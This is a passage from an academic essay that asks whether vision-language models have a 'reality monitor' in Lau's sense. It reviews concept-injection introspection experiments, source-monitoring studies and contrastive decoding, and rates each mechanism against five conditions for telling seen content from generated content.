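The five conditions describe a function that a system could perform whether or not it has experiences. In their account of memory, Johnson and Raye make no claim about what makes a state conscious. The experiments on imagined patterns measure judgements, which several theories of consciousness could accommodate.

Lau's theory adds the claim that this function determines which perceptions are conscious. Michel describes a robot with noisy colour sensors, a discriminator and a general system for forming beliefs. The robot might say it knows nothing red is present but still has the urge to believe something is. He considers such a robot as good a guess as any at what a conscious artificial system would be like, provided it also judges how similar colours are by how well its sensors can tell them apart. Phillips and Brown reply that it seems easy to conceive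 of a system that has the monitoring mechanism but no experience. They also question some of the evidence that perception without a positive verdict is unconscious. Much of that evidence comes from blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they can't see. These people may have weak experiences that they are too cautious to report.

Butlin, Long and colleagues treat monitoring as one of many indicators of consciousness, and assume as a working hypothesis that the right computations are sufficient for consciousness. Someone who rejects that hypothesis can still use the five conditions, because whether a network distinguishes its visual input from what it generated is a question about its mechanism and behaviour.

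## Can a model tell what it saw from what it generated?

When a model writes "fork" about a table that has no fork, researchers usually can't be sure whether the word came from a misread shadow in the image or from the language prior. To test whether the model can tell the two apart, they have to control the source. The easiest tests ask a model to distinguish two inputs, or to recognise words it wrote earlier in a conversation. The most direct test adds a concept to the model's activations and asks whether the model saw it in the image.

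### Image or caption

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, paired photographs with captions of unrelated scenes, such as a giraffe by a window with a sentence about kites. They asked 11 open models either what was in the image or what was in the caption. Another language model judged which source each answer drew on, and agreed with people on 88 of 100 answers. The researchers summarised the results as selectivity:

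$$S = \frac{n_{\text{requested}} - n_{\text{other}}}{n_{\text{requested}} + n_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{requested}}$ is the number of answers that drew on the source the question asked about, and $n_{\text{other}}$ is the number that drew on the other source. A model that always uses the right source scores 1, and one that always uses the wrong source scores −1. A model that always describes the image scores 0 across both questions. A selectivity of 0.6 means that 80% of the counted answers used the right source.

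Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1. Many smaller models often confused the sources, and InstructBLIP-7B scored below 0. Models that mark the beginning and end of the image with special tokens generally did better than those without them. But the models without markers, such as LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, are also older, so this comparison can't show that the markers help.

Hua and colleagues therefore removed the markers, or swapped the image's markers with the label "Caption:", in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Gemma-3-12B and InternVL3-14B. If these models relied on markers alone, selectivity would fall to 0 without them and turn negative after the swap. It fell in both cases but stayed positive. Answers about the image remained accurate, while answers about the caption dropped to about chance accuracy.

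Image tokens hardly need a label, because a linear probe could already distinguish them from words with 99.9% accuracy before the language model's first layer. A caption has no similar feature that separates it from the rest of the prompt. Removing the label had little effect when the researchers called the sentence "text" instead of "caption", but a large effect when they called it a "document". Some of the errors may therefore reflect uncertainty about what "caption" refers to rather than about where the content came from.

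The markers also affect the activations of the content they introduce. When the researchers removed the markers but copied in the content's activations from a normal run, selectivity for captions rose from near 0 to about 0.6 in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They then trained vectors that pushed Qwen2.5-VL-32B's selectivity close to −1 when added at the marker positions in early and middle layers. Changing an internal state can change which source the model reports. But the trained vectors made the answers ungrammatical, and vectors at the first or last position caused a weaker version of the same error.

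The image and the caption both come from outside the model, so a model could distinguish them perfectly and still describe a fork in the image that came from its own language prior.

### Words the model wrote

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a memory test designed for people. The model either receives two words and copies the second, or receives one word and makes up a second. It then labels the second word as external or internal. The task involves no images. The researchers tested six models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 16×17B, and two versions each of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B.

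When asked within the same trial, all six models recognised 100% of their own words. They could do this by rereading the conversation. If the user's message contains only one word, the model can infer that it wrote the second, without any record of how it produced that word. Ranjan and colleagues also attribute the perfect score to retrieval from context.

A tendency to answer "internal" would also raise this score. When each step of a trial had its own turn, Gemma 3 12B labeled about half of the supplied words "internal", even among those it had copied correctly. Some other errors are debatable. When all the steps shared one turn, the same model replaced 63% of the supplied words with different ones, and answering "internal" for these counted as wrong even though the model had generated the word it wrote.

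In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before answering any questions about sources. Across runs with and without feedback on each answer, accuracy averaged 47.6% for their own words and 66.4% for supplied words. Accuracy was 38.5% and 76.3% without feedback, and 56.7% and 56.5% with it.

Without feedback, the models identified the source of supplied words more accurately than that of their own, mostly because they preferred to answer "external". They gave that answer for 76.3% of the supplied words and 61.5% of their own. For most models, $d'$ was close to zero. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a $d'$ of 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20, which would give an unbiased observer about 84% and 79% correct answers. With feedback, Gemma 3 12B's $d'$ fell to −0.95 after 10 pairs, which means that it distinguished the sources to some extent but tended to give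 them the wrong labels.

The word pairs were part of the same conversation, so even after the delay a model could in principle look them up, unlike a person relying on memory. The researchers left the software's default limit on context length in place, and if the longer conversations exceeded it, some pairs may have dropped out. Either way, the low scores mainly reflect how poorly these models used a longer transcript, and they don't establish whether a model's activations contain a usable sign that it generated a word.

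### Injected thoughts in language models

In concept injection, a researcher adds content to a model's activations and therefore knows where that content came from. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told several Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they noticed one. Lindsey obtained a direction for "bread" by recording a model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations for other words. Lindsey then added this direction to the model's activations while it answered.

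Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It reported the injection before writing the concept's name, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own answer. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose right answer was "no".

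Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to reality monitoring. Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", into the transcript as the model's answer, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, but did so less often when Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into its activations before the inserted answer. Injecting the concept afterwards had no such effect. The model's judgement about whether it had intended the word therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the transcript.

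Lindsey counts a model's report as introspective only if it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes. That influence must be internal, without passing through the model's written output. The model must also represent the state as its own before describing it, though Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models can detect an injected concept without identifying it. The researchers injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Across layers, Qwen3-235B reported at most 53.9% of the injections and correctly named at most 13.9% of the concepts. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Correct names also came later in its answers than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before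 the answer began, Qwen3-235B detected it almost as often but, at later layers, mentioned the right concept much less. This suggests that the injected direction often produced correct names by pushing the model towards the word, without the model recognising the concept.

Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show that an injection can easily produce strange claims. At one of the settings where Qwen3-235B seemed to introspect best, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts even more often at that setting, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects something real, at least at some layers.

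In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what a model detects when it reports an injection. A model that notices anything unusual will report injections correctly if the only alternative is an ordinary trial. The researchers therefore added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. When asked to choose only between injection and no injection, Gemma-3-27B reported 10.9% of the real injections but called 48.5% of the prompt-only trials injections.

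In this version, the model had no way to report that the prompt was the cause. Singh and colleagues then offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. With one wording of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B classified 40.2% of real injections correctly and 37.6% as prompt manipulation. This supports the objection, but the model also classified 55% of the manipulated prompts as ordinary trials, even though the manipulation was visible in the prompt, so its errors may come partly from misunderstanding the task.

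Singh and colleagues also argue that a model could get a better result without representing its own states, because a simple rule, such as reporting an injection whenever activations are unusually large, could identify the source correctly. Conversely, a model could represent the content of its states without knowing where that content came from.

### Adding a picture

*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) extends concept injection to vision-language models. In the prompt, the researchers tell the model that they sometimes inject thoughts and that an injected thought is separate from the image. The model then fills in three fields: SEEN (the main object in the image), INJECTED ("yes" or "no") and THOUGHT (the injected concept). If the picture shows a laptop and the researchers inject "airplane", the right answers are "laptop", "yes" and "airplane".

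They changed the activation $h$ at each chosen position by

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\hat{v}_c$$

where $\hat{v}_c$ is the direction for concept $c$, scaled to length 1. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 thus adds a vector a fifth as long as the activation itself. To inject a thought, they added the direction at the positions that open the answer and at every token the model then wrote. The activations for the image and the question stayed as they were. In other trials, they added a direction only at the image tokens.

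The main score counts a trial as correct if the model reports an injection, names the concept under THOUGHT and does not name it under SEEN. With a plain grey image, Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 44.7% of 150 trials and met all three requirements in 34.7%. The researchers had chosen the layer and strength using 50 of the concepts, but the model still met all three requirements in 33.0% of trials with the other 100. It reported an injection in three of the 972 trials without one (0.3%), and never when the researchers injected a random direction of the same relative size.

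The automatic scoring counts some loose associations as matches, such as "loyalty" for a dog. Counting only the exact word lowers the rate from 34.7% to 31.3%. To test whether the injection just pushed the model towards the word, the researchers repeated the injection with a prompt that asked for the first word that came to mind. With that prompt, Gemma-3-27B gave the injected concept in only 3.3% of trials.

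These results partly answer the earlier objections. About 78% of Gemma-3-27B's reports of an injection met all three requirements, so most were not default guesses like "apple". If the model were only sensitive to disturbance in general, it should also have reported random directions, although a meaningful direction may disturb later layers more than a random one of the same size. The study did not include Singh and colleagues' condition, in which only the prompt promoted a concept. In their test, which used a different prompt and layer, the same model had noticed far fewer injections.

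The other five models did much worse. All figures in the table are for grey images and are percentages of trials.

| Model | Reports the injected concept as an injection | Reports a random direction as an injection | Names the concept exactly as a thought | Names it as the first word in mind | Names it as seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7 | 0.0 | 31.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
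| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 21.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0 | 21.3 | 5.3 | did not follow the prompt | 48.7 |

Qwen3-VL-8B detected more injections than Gemma-3-27B but rarely named the concept, the pattern Lederman and Mahowald describe. LLaVA-1.5-7B reported injections of random directions almost as often as injections of concepts. InternVL3.5-8B reported an injection in 150 of 151 trials that had none, and the thought it named was often a word associated with the visible object, such as "ripe" for an apple. Only Gemma-3-27B named the concept more often when asked about thoughts than when asked for any word.

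### Thoughts reported as sights

Even Gemma-3-27B often got the source wrong. With a grey image, it listed the injected object as seen in none of the trials at $\alpha = 0.1$, 22.7% at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4. Stronger internal signals were more likely to count as seen, as the reality threshold proposed for people would predict. The errors could also be explained more simply. An injected direction pushes the model towards a word wherever a noun fits, and SEEN is the first field that takes one, so a strong push could fill it without any judgement about the source.

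If that were the whole explanation, a visible object should help, because it gives the model something else to write under SEEN. It did help in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where correct identification rose from 6.7% to 16.0%. In Gemma-3-27B, however, correct identification fell from 34.7% to 2.7%, and reports of any injection fell from 44.7% to 15.3%. The model usually named the visible object correctly but no longer mentioned the thought. With real photographs of 36 kinds of object, correct identification fell from 41.7% to 1.9%.

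The wording of the prompt had an equally large effect on the same injections in Gemma-3-27B:

| Prompt, with a grey image | Correct identification, % | Concept reported as seen, % |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.7 | 22.7 |
| Without the sentence that separates thoughts from the image | 10.0 | 65 |
| INJECTED asked before SEEN | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| Introduction adapted from Lindsey | 0.0 | 52.0 |

One sentence in the instructions on how thoughts differ from images more than tripled the success rate. Such a general explanation doesn't tell the model which source applies in a given trial, but a system that reliably tracked the source should need less help from the instructions. Another rewording led Gemma-3-27B to report injected thoughts for 93% of the pictures of objects when nothing had been injected, naming associations such as "temptation" for an apple.

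The model sometimes failed to identify a concept that it still had available. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared layer 45 activations between injection trials where the model leaned towards "yes" and trials where it leaned towards "no". When INJECTED came first, adding the difference raised correct identification from 0% to 38.7% on concepts they had not used to compute it. With the introduction adapted from Lindsey, the same change raised "yes" answers to 39%, but correct identification reached only 2.7%, and the model still reported seeing the concept in 49% of trials. So in the first case the model had withheld a concept it could name, while in the second it kept treating the concept as part of the image.

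### Where in the network the confusion arises

Thought injections worked best in layer 37 of Gemma-3-27B's 62 layers. On the 50 concepts used to choose the settings, the model identified the injected thought correctly 0% of the time in layer 21, 16% in layer 29 and 38% in layer 37. Layer 33 gave weaker but steadier results. When another object was visible, the model still reported an injection in 45% of layer 33 trials, and correctly named both the object and the thought in about 9%.

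To find out at what stage of processing a visible object suppresses reports of a thought, the researchers replaced the object's image tokens with those of the grey image from a chosen layer onwards. Replacing them from layer 5 or 15 restored correct identification to about 33%. From layer 25 or later, identification stayed below 3%, and the model reported seeing the injected concept in 69 to 77% of trials. By then, the text positions had apparently taken in information from the photograph. The researchers suggest, but did not directly test, that this early processing establishes that there is something to see and the injection then determines what the model identifies it as.

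Results were much more consistent when concepts entered through the image tokens. For these trials, the researchers computed visual directions from pictures of each object, because directions derived from text had no specific effect on those tokens. The table gives selected results for Gemma-3-27B with a grey image.

| Where the direction entered | $\alpha$ | Concept reported as seen, % | Injection reported, % | Correct identification, % |
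|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, layer 26 | 1.0 | 43.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Image tokens, before the first language-model layer | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Image tokens, layer 5 | 0.4 | 62.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Image tokens, layer 21 | 0.2 | 46.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer positions, layer 37 | 0.2 | 22.7 | 44.7 | 34.7 |

When the concept was injected at the image tokens, the model reported seeing it in up to 62% of trials and never correctly identified it as a thought. Injections in layers 29 and 37 had no effect, which fits the finding that the text positions receive most of their image information before layer 25.

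It is debatable whether these answers are failures of source monitoring. The researchers altered the image tokens to resemble those of a picture of the object, and later layers receive the image only through these tokens. As with Gershman's discriminator, a monitor cannot tell two sources apart if both give it the same input. However, the altered tokens were probably not identical to real ones, and the model can detect some disturbances to them. When a random direction was injected in layer 21, the model reported an injection in up to 46% of trials, although this was at an $\alpha$ of 0.8, four times the strength used for the concept in that layer.

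### From injected concepts to false captions

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tested whether injected concepts lead to object hallucination when the prompt doesn't mention thoughts. They gave Gemma-3-27B 108 MSCOCO photographs, injected the concept of an object absent from each photograph's labels, and asked for a one-sentence caption. Without an injection, no caption mentioned the object. Adding the object's direction at the answer positions put it into 5% of captions at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 42% at $\alpha = 0.4$. Adding its visual direction at the image tokens in layer 21 put it into 87% at $\alpha = 0.2$. Unrelated and random directions never made the captions mention it.

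The answers to POPE-style questions changed much less. When asked whether the absent object was in the image, the model wrongly answered "yes" for 7% of the photographs without an injection and 12 to 19% with one. Unrelated and random directions caused similar increases, so the change was not specific to the injected object. The model would often mention a pizza in a caption but, in a separate run, answer "no" when asked whether the picture contained one. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues had found a smaller gap of this kind when they asked LLaVA-1.5-7B about objects it had wrongly mentioned in its own captions. One possible reason is that a direct question makes the model search for a pizza in a particular place, whereas the injection adds the same direction to every image token.

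The caption experiment shows that a concept activated inside a model can appear in its description as if it were in the photograph. The researchers leave open whether ordinary hallucinations arise this way. They stress that injection is artificial and that the rates they measured don't describe introspection under natural conditions.

In their measurements, asking about a concept shifts Gemma-3-27B's layer-37 activations by an average of about 4,100 units from the baseline, while an artificial injection at $\alpha = 0.2$ adds about 10,300, or 2.5 times as much. The model usually failed to notice an injection at $\alpha = 0.1$, which is still slightly larger than the natural shift. A language prior that favours "fork" may produce an even smaller change that also fits the scene.

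The researchers also used instructions to create internal content, telling Gemma-3-27B to write a fixed sentence about a picture while either imagining another object or not thinking about it. For 95 to 99% of concepts, the model's activations in layers 37 to 61 were closer to the object's direction when it was told to imagine the object than when it was told not to think about it. This resembles human imagery more than an injection does, but the researchers measured only activations and did not ask the model whether it had seen the imagined object.

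## Does any of these mechanisms count as a reality monitor?

When Gemma-3-27B correctly reported an injected concept as a thought, it distinguished that concept from what was in the image. No decoding method makes this distinction, but the model did so only under some prompts and mostly with a blank image. The table rates these reports and seven other mechanisms against the five working conditions for a reality monitor. None of the studies of these mechanisms used the conditions, so the ratings are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

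| Mechanism | Generated content can pass for perceived | A state varies with the source | A process in the system reads it | The verdict governs what counts as seen | No label needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding | Partly: image and prior feed the same word scores | Weakly: the gap between runs follows dependence on the image | Partly: the decoder reads it, the network does not | No: it shifts the odds of a word | Yes: the word's source is computed, not given |
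| NoLan's variable weighting | Partly: the same competition over words | Weakly: the runs are also close when the image confirms the prior | Partly: a formula in the decoder reads it | No: one weight covers all candidate words | Yes: it needs only the two runs |
| SAFE score | Partly: the same competition over words | Weakly: it barely separates false objects from other words | Only when SAFE's decoder uses the score | No: at most it makes a word less likely | Yes: it needs only the two runs |
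| Trained probes | Partly: an answer may rest on the text alone | Partly: activations reveal a little more than the answer's words | No: the researchers' software reads it | No: the model's answer stays the same | Yes: only the training needs labels |
| Routing heads | Partly: visible and stored colours compete | Not shown: activity follows the source requested | Partly: later layers use the heads' output | Partly: they select an answer without judging its origin | No: words such as "usually" name the source |
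| Image marker tokens | No: image and caption both come from outside | Yes: image tokens differ clearly from words | Yes: swapping markers changes answers | Partly: they affect which input an answer draws on | No: the markers are labels |
| External object detectors | Partly: the captioner can confuse the two, the detector cannot | No: the result depends on the scene | Partly: the correction program reads the result | Partly: it changes the caption only | Yes: it needs only the photograph |
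| Gemma-3-27B's reports of injected concepts | Yes: it lists some injected objects as seen | Partly: the place and strength of injection matter | Partly: the network produces the report itself | Unreliably: injected objects still enter captions | Partly: the prompt explains thoughts but labels no trial |

No mechanism meets every condition. Routing heads and image markers act inside the network, but they depend on words or tokens that already indicate which source to use. Contrastive decoding, SAFE and probes don't need those cues, but software outside the network makes the comparison. Gemma-3-27B's reports come closest, because the network produces them itself and nothing in the prompt reveals the correct report for an individual trial.

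### The case for contrastive decoding

Someone who doubts that they saw a fork can ask whether they would have said "fork" without looking. Contrastive decoding runs something close to this test for every word by changing the image in a second run and measuring how the word's probability changes. This makes it a small experiment, whereas a probe finds only a correlation. People can't repeat a moment of perception with their eyes closed, so in this respect contrastive decoding provides better evidence about a word's source than a person has.

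The test works on the false "fork" from the opening example. When the image tokens had too little influence, "fork" led "cup" by 51% to 40%. Compared with the text alone, the photograph made "fork" less likely, lowering its logit from 3 to 2.75, and "cup" more likely, raising its logit from 2 to 2.5. Subtracting the text-only logits with $\alpha = 1$ puts "cup" ahead of "fork" by 57% to 35%.

Contrastive decoding seems better at identifying where a word came from than at reducing hallucination. In the earlier example of a sugar bowl that resembled a cup, the subtraction promoted the word "cup", which was false but did come from the picture.

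A model can also name an object correctly without visual evidence of it. Suppose a fork is hidden under a napkin, and the model writes "fork" because forks are common on tables. The word is true, but a reality monitor should classify it as a guess. CHAIR and POPE check words against what is in the image, so a good score on either doesn't show that a model tracks where its words came from.

### What the subtraction leaves out

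With "fork" at 35%, a model that samples its words would still write it about one time in three. The false word would then become part of the caption, and both runs would receive it as text at the next step. If the user later asked whether the model had seen the fork or assumed it, the model would have the image tokens and the transcript, but no record of the comparison.

Lau's theory requires a more lasting result. Closer To Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory* describes the higher-order representation as a tag that gives the status of a sensory signal and a gate that directs the signal to further processing. Contrastive decoding produces neither, because it changes how likely the model is to output "fork" without classifying the fork as seen or guessed.

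NoLan's variable weight can be the same for a false fork that the prior supplied and a real one that the image confirmed, although it may look more like a classification because it rises when the two runs agree. Ren and colleagues present it as a measure of how strong the language prior is for each token, unlike methods that assume a uniform prior or one that depends only on length. But the weight is a single number for all the candidate words at one step. In the fork example, it would be 1.60. If the image had its full influence and "cup" led clearly, it would be 1.45. If there really were a fork on the table, and the image raised the logit of "fork" by 1, the weight would again be 1.60.

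The real fork also shows why the subtraction's bias against predictable objects makes it a poor test of a word's source. Either the text or the image would be enough to produce the word, so the subtraction treats it as a guess. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a familiar problem for any account that identifies a cause by what would have happened without it. A person looking at the table would rightly say that they saw the fork, however much they had expected it. The problem is common in captions, because most objects that models name are present and many of those are predictable.

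A defender of contrastive decoding might reply that the decoder is part of the system. This is reasonable, because the network only produces scores and some program has to choose a word from them. Excluding a process because it lies outside the model's weights would be arbitrary. In people, too, the monitor may be in a different brain region from the one that processes the image. If we count the decoder, a process in the system reads a state that varies, at least roughly, with the source.

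However, this reply still leaves the model without a verdict. The decoder discards the gap between the runs once it has chosen a word, and the network receives only the word. A small addition to the decoder would fix this by storing the gap beside each object word and letting the model consult that record when a user asks about the fork. VCD, M3ID and NoLan keep no such record, and a monitor based on one would still misclassify objects that are both expected and visible.

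### Is a language prior anything like imagery?

The first condition assumes that the system generates content that could be mistaken for perception. A language prior may not be such content. Someone who completes "knife and" with "fork" has not imagined a fork on the table and has no reason to wonder whether they saw one. If the prior is only a guess about words, a model that writes "fork" resembles a witness who fills a gap in their testimony with a likely detail.

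Human expectations can go further. Michel cites evidence that expecting a stimulus can activate its representation in the brain before the stimulus appears. In a vision-language model, the equivalent would be a caption that made the image tokens more fork-like. That can't happen in the usual design, because the image tokens come before the caption and receive no information from it.

Visual and verbal content become more alike later in the network. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared directions for 150 concepts in Gemma-3-27B, computed once from pictures and once from text. The text direction closest to a picture direction stood for the same concept in only 4% of cases in layer 13, but in 67% in layer 53. A fork in the image and one merely predicted from context may therefore be easy to tell apart early on but hard near the output. The comparison is imperfect because the picture directions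 came from image tokens and the text directions from the end of a prompt.

The answer to the question about imagery changes what the missing monitor would explain:

- If the prior is only a guess about words, ordinary captioning does not meet the first condition. The model then needs to use its evidence better, and the lack of a perceptual monitor does not explain why it hallucinates.
- If the prior produces something that later layers treat like perceived content, the condition holds, and a monitor could prevent some hallucinations.

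The evidence fits an answer in between. The prior begins as a guess about words, but it competes with visual information in the same late activations. Once the model has written "fork", it generates the rest of its text as if that word described the scene. Johnson and Raye's account covers this better than Lau's because it concerns memories of any self-generated content, including thoughts. Lau's applies more naturally to the vision encoders that *SHIELD* describes, which represent common objects even when their input is meaningless. This false activity occurs within perception itself and does not involve language.

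Identifying who wrote a word doesn't solve the problem either. Ranjan and colleagues found that most of their text-only models' errors about supplied words came from misreading them. For trials without such a misreading, they estimated accuracy of at least 90.9% in the models for which the estimate was reliable. A captioning model could be equally good at identifying "fork" as its own word and still be unable to determine whether the picture led it to write the word.

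### Outside judges and internal reports

An external detector handles the false fork more decisively than contrastive decoding. In RVCD, YOLO finds no fork in the photograph, so the word's score falls. But YOLO would return the same result if the captioner had misread a shadow, guessed from the text, or never mentioned a fork. Its output is a separate check of what is on the table and contains no information about why the captioner produced the word. If the captioner guessed a fork that was really there, YOLO would detect the fork and the guess would go unnoticed.

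Routing heads are harder to classify, because they are part of the network and removing them changes most answers about an object's usual colour. Their role also resembles that of the gate in Lau's theory. But the gate should respond to whether a signal reflects the world, and the experiments varied which source was needed to answer the question. A head could pass on "red" because the question contains "usually", without detecting that "red" came from memory. The caption "Next to the bowl is a" doesn't specify a source, and nobody has shown that these heads respond to where "fork" came from in such cases.

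Gemma-3-27B provides the best evidence that a model can read its own state. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues restored correct reports under one prompt by adding a direction in layer 45, so an internal state influences whether the model reports a thought. But the same direction can also produce false reports. When they added it under their standard prompt with no concept injected, the model reported a thought in 83% of trials and named concepts such as "apple" and "happiness".

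In these experiments, the text positions received image information first, injected thoughts were easiest to identify in later layers, and the direction that affects the "yes" or "no" answer acted later still. This order would be consistent with a monitor between perception and report, but the researchers caution that their interventions do not show that these processes use separate circuits.

Gemma-3-27B would probably fail on the false fork, because the internal signal would be weak and the table would be in view. It would most likely list the fork as seen or not mention it as a thought, but nobody has tested this with an ordinary hallucination.

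### Strict and permissive verdicts on AI

Lau has judged AI systems both strictly and more generously. In *Higher-order theories do just fine* (2021), Michel and Lau answer critics of the higher-order theory. The critics argue that if "higher-order thought" has its everyday meaning, it is unclear how the theory applies to systems unlike us, and that if any two-stage computation counts, a network with a handful of nodes could be conscious. Michel and Lau reply that a perceptual monitor requires much more than a second stage. It must distinguish internally generated sensory activity from activity with an external cause, separate meaningful signals from noise, and send its output to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. They conclude that no AI system of the time did this, whatever its size.

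They accept that a machine could do so in principle, but warn that it may be much harder than people think. The monitor would have to work in real time with the right kind of sensory system, and the only efficient hardware might be so brain-like that it was essentially biological.

In *Engineering Sentience*, which Lau co-wrote, Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025) suggest that large language models have made a central system for reasoning and decisions much easier to build. They say it seems "relatively easy" to build AI that is sentient in their functional sense. Such a system must have sensory signals that it can't easily ignore, and it must represent each signal by its similarity to others, as people experience red as closer to pink than to blue. They don't claim that such a machine would be fully conscious in the way people are.

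The two papers set different standards, so they do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that the strict verdict on current vision-language models now depends mainly on the first requirement. A model such as Gemma-3-27B can reason about many subjects, but it does not reliably distinguish what it generated from what it saw.

More permissive readings require less of the monitor. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that if AI systems can audit their internal states to explain their own workings, developers are in effect building a mechanism for higher-order thought. Gemma-3-27B's successful reports could qualify, but so could a model's accurate report of its confidence in a sum, which has nothing to do with perception. The paper also describes a regress objection. If the higher-order thought must itself be conscious, it needs another thought above it, and if it is unconscious,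 it is unclear how it makes anything else conscious. Lau accepts an unconscious monitor, which avoids the regress, but he still has to explain how such a monitor makes anything else conscious.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the indicator from Butlin, Long and colleagues that concerns belief and action. It reports evidence that monitoring influences both in language models, but makes no claim about whether the models are conscious. On a strict reading, this evidence covers only the later half of the requirement. The indicator also assumes a monitor that separates reliable perception from noise, and evidence that a language model monitors its beliefs does not show that it monitors perception.

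Lindsey is similarly cautious about the injection experiments on Claude. The experiments might count as evidence of access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and report. But Lindsey says they do not directly address phenomenal consciousness, or whether there is anything it is like to be the model.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that such theories can settle the question. In *AI and Consciousness*, he notes that building a conscious robot would be fairly straightforward on Lau's view, and raises what he calls the Problem of Minimal Instantiation. Any computer that can read its own memory arguably represents its own processing, so a loose version of a higher-order theory would make most computers conscious. A theorist can reply that these computers have the wrong kind of self-representation, represent the wrong kind of states, or lack something else, but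 must then specify what consciousness requires. Schwitzgebel also objects that the evidence comes from people and other vertebrates, so even if the theory is right about them, extending it to AI requires a large leap.

Lau also warns, in AlphaGalileo's *Can AI Really Be Conscious?*, that findings cited for many current theories may reflect general information processing instead of consciousness. That weakens any verdict, strict or permissive, on whether a model is conscious. It does not affect the narrower question of whether the model tracks the source of "fork".

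Lau's theory also requires perception to be stubborn, and models may not meet this requirement. Interalia Magazine's *Is consciousness a battle between your beliefs and perceptions?*, a reprint of an essay by Lau, points out that some primates are amused by magic tricks, which suggests they notice when what they see conflicts with what they know. In DO-Bench, by contrast, older models such as LLaVA-1.5-7B often denied a visible object after a user said it was absent. This is only weak evidence that these models lack stubborn perception, because people also correct what they say about a visual illusion they still see.

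### What a qualifying design would add

Demin and colleagues sketch an architecture that would fill several gaps in the table. One network processes the sensory input, as a vision encoder does now. Separate second-order networks read its layers, and each outputs the probability that what it reads is accurate. A central system, which could be a language model, receives these probabilities as "epistemic tags" attached to the signals. Their rule for choosing between interpretations $i$ of a signal $S$ is

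$$D(S, E(S)) = \arg\max_i \, f_i(S)\,E(S)$$

where $f_i(S)$ is the support for an interpretation and $E(S)$ the tag. As written, the rule can't correct the fork. The tag has the same value for every interpretation, so it can't change their order. With "fork" at 51% and "cup" at 40%, a tag of 0.3 gives 15% and 12%, and "fork" still wins. The design needs a separate tag for each object. With invented tags of 0.2 for "fork" and 0.9 for "cup", the products are 10% and 36%, and "cup" wins.

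The second-order networks also have to learn what to look for. Demin and colleagues suggest training them on cases where the accuracy of a signal is known, or checking one sense against another. They also suggest checking whether an object behaves as it should when the system moves. Where no such check is available, the networks could predict the next sensory state from earlier ones and trust a signal less when the error is high:

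$$\text{prediction error} = \lVert h(S_t) - \hat{h}(S_t) \rVert^2$$

Here $h(S_t)$ is the actual representation at time $t$ and $\hat{h}(S_t)$ is the predicted one. This approach may work for random noise, which is hard to predict, but it suits language priors badly. A single photograph has no next moment to predict. A hallucinated fork is also convincing because it is predictable, so a monitor that counts predictable content as real would misclassify it.

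Concept injection could provide better training examples, because researchers know which concepts they added and where. The examples would have to include weak injections that fit the scene, or the monitor might learn to detect only large disturbances. They would also have to include expected objects that are visible, or the monitor might wrongly treat every predictable word as a guess, as contrastive decoding does.

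Michel's idea of a pointer suggests how to store the result. For each object, the system would record which image tokens support it and a tag such as "seen" or "assumed". The cup's entry would point to the patches that show it, and the fork's entry would point to no patches. This record has to feed back into the network, for example by reducing later layers' attention to content tagged "assumed". It also has to remain available after the model generates the word, so that the model can answer a later question with "I assumed there was a fork" and a robot can look again before reaching for one.

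Such a system could meet all five working conditions and still lack the persistence that Lau's theory requires. Under that theory, if the monitor mistook a shadow for a fork, the impression of a fork would remain even after the user pointed out the error. Developers of a captioning model would probably prefer a tag that new evidence can change.
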